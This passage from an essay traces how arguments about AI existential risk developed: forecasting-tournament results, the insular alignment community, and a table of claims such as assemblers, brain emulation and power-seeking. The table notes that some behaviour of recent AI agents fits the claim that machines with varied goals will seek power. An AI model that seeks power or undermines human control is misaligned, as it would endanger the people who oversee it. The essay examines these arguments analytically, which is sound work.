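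Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so they didn't disagree because they misunderstood each other. They differed more in what they counted as evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

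Scholars in other fields can be just as stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and most of the others said it was complicated. Those scholars could at least collect new data together, but people who disagree about AI in 2100 can't test their predictions with an experiment.

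By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, so those forecasts can be compared with events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. But on AI, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most. This is evidence against the sceptics' assumption of slow change. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control.

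### The advantages of a closed circle

If the early singularitarians had needed the approval of established scientists, they might have had to give up the subject. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off work on alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The AAAI panel of 2009 had felt comfortable leaving its reasons unpublished. With its own website and a few rich supporters, a small group could keep working on a question that now occupies governments and large companies, even while it was wrong about nanotechnology.

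Although the field was isolated from outsiders, it still faced criticism. Hanson, Christiano, Grace and Garfinkel all belonged to the community or worked closely with it, and they identified the gaps in its arguments more precisely than most professors did. They had read the arguments and cared whether the conclusion was true. The forums also made criticism faster. Readers corrected Yudkowsky's account of Moravec soon after he posted it, while a letter to a journal would have taken months.

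Insiders were much better at spotting gaps in an argument than at supplying missing facts. When Cannell and his critics disagreed about the physics of the brain, a reader who couldn't tell who was right offered a $250 prize for someone to check. Grace could show that nobody had established how often technological progress jumps, and then collect cases. But the measurements of falling research productivity came from economists, and the work on carbon pairs on silicon came from a laboratory.

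### Exposed and sheltered arguments

If isolation were the main cause of bad arguments, those that met the most outside criticism should have turned out best. They didn't.

| Claim | Outside scrutiny | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular assemblers are feasible | Heavy from 2001 | Drexler narrowed his version, but Yudkowsky was still using a broad one in 2022 |
| Researchers will have working models of the brain by the mid-2020s | Heavy from about 2008 | Kurzweil defended it, and the date passed |
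| A known amount of computing matches a brain | Moderate; Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts in 2020 | One number became a wide range |
| Self-improvement has strong returns | Little in the 2000s, much more from economists since 2017 | An unmeasured assumption became a quantity that people can estimate |
| Machines with many different goals will seek power | Little before 2019 | Mostly insiders refined it, and some behaviour of recent agents fits it |

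The table can't show that criticism does harm, because scientists chose which claims to attack. They attacked assemblers and brain scans because those claims were specific and looked wrong. Vaguer claims about motives and returns gave them less to attack, so those claims could survive without being any more accurate. With only five cases, a different choice of claims could also change the pattern.

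These cases show that public criticism isn't enough to improve an argument. Smalley and Myers published their criticisms openly, but Drexler and Kurzweil had already staked their reputations on the claims and had strong reason to defend them. Carlsmith and Davidson consulted specialists while they could still change their reports, and both reports deal openly with the main difficulties.

Following one claim over time is a fairer comparison because the subject stays the same. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued on a blog that AI self-improvement would run away, but he had no measurements to support this. Economists who later took up the question produced an equation, a threshold and a list of ways the claim could be wrong. Outside scrutiny can't explain all of the improvement, because better data on AI research became available in the same years. The economists also left the conclusion open, so Yudkowsky's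 original claim was badly supported but not necessarily false.
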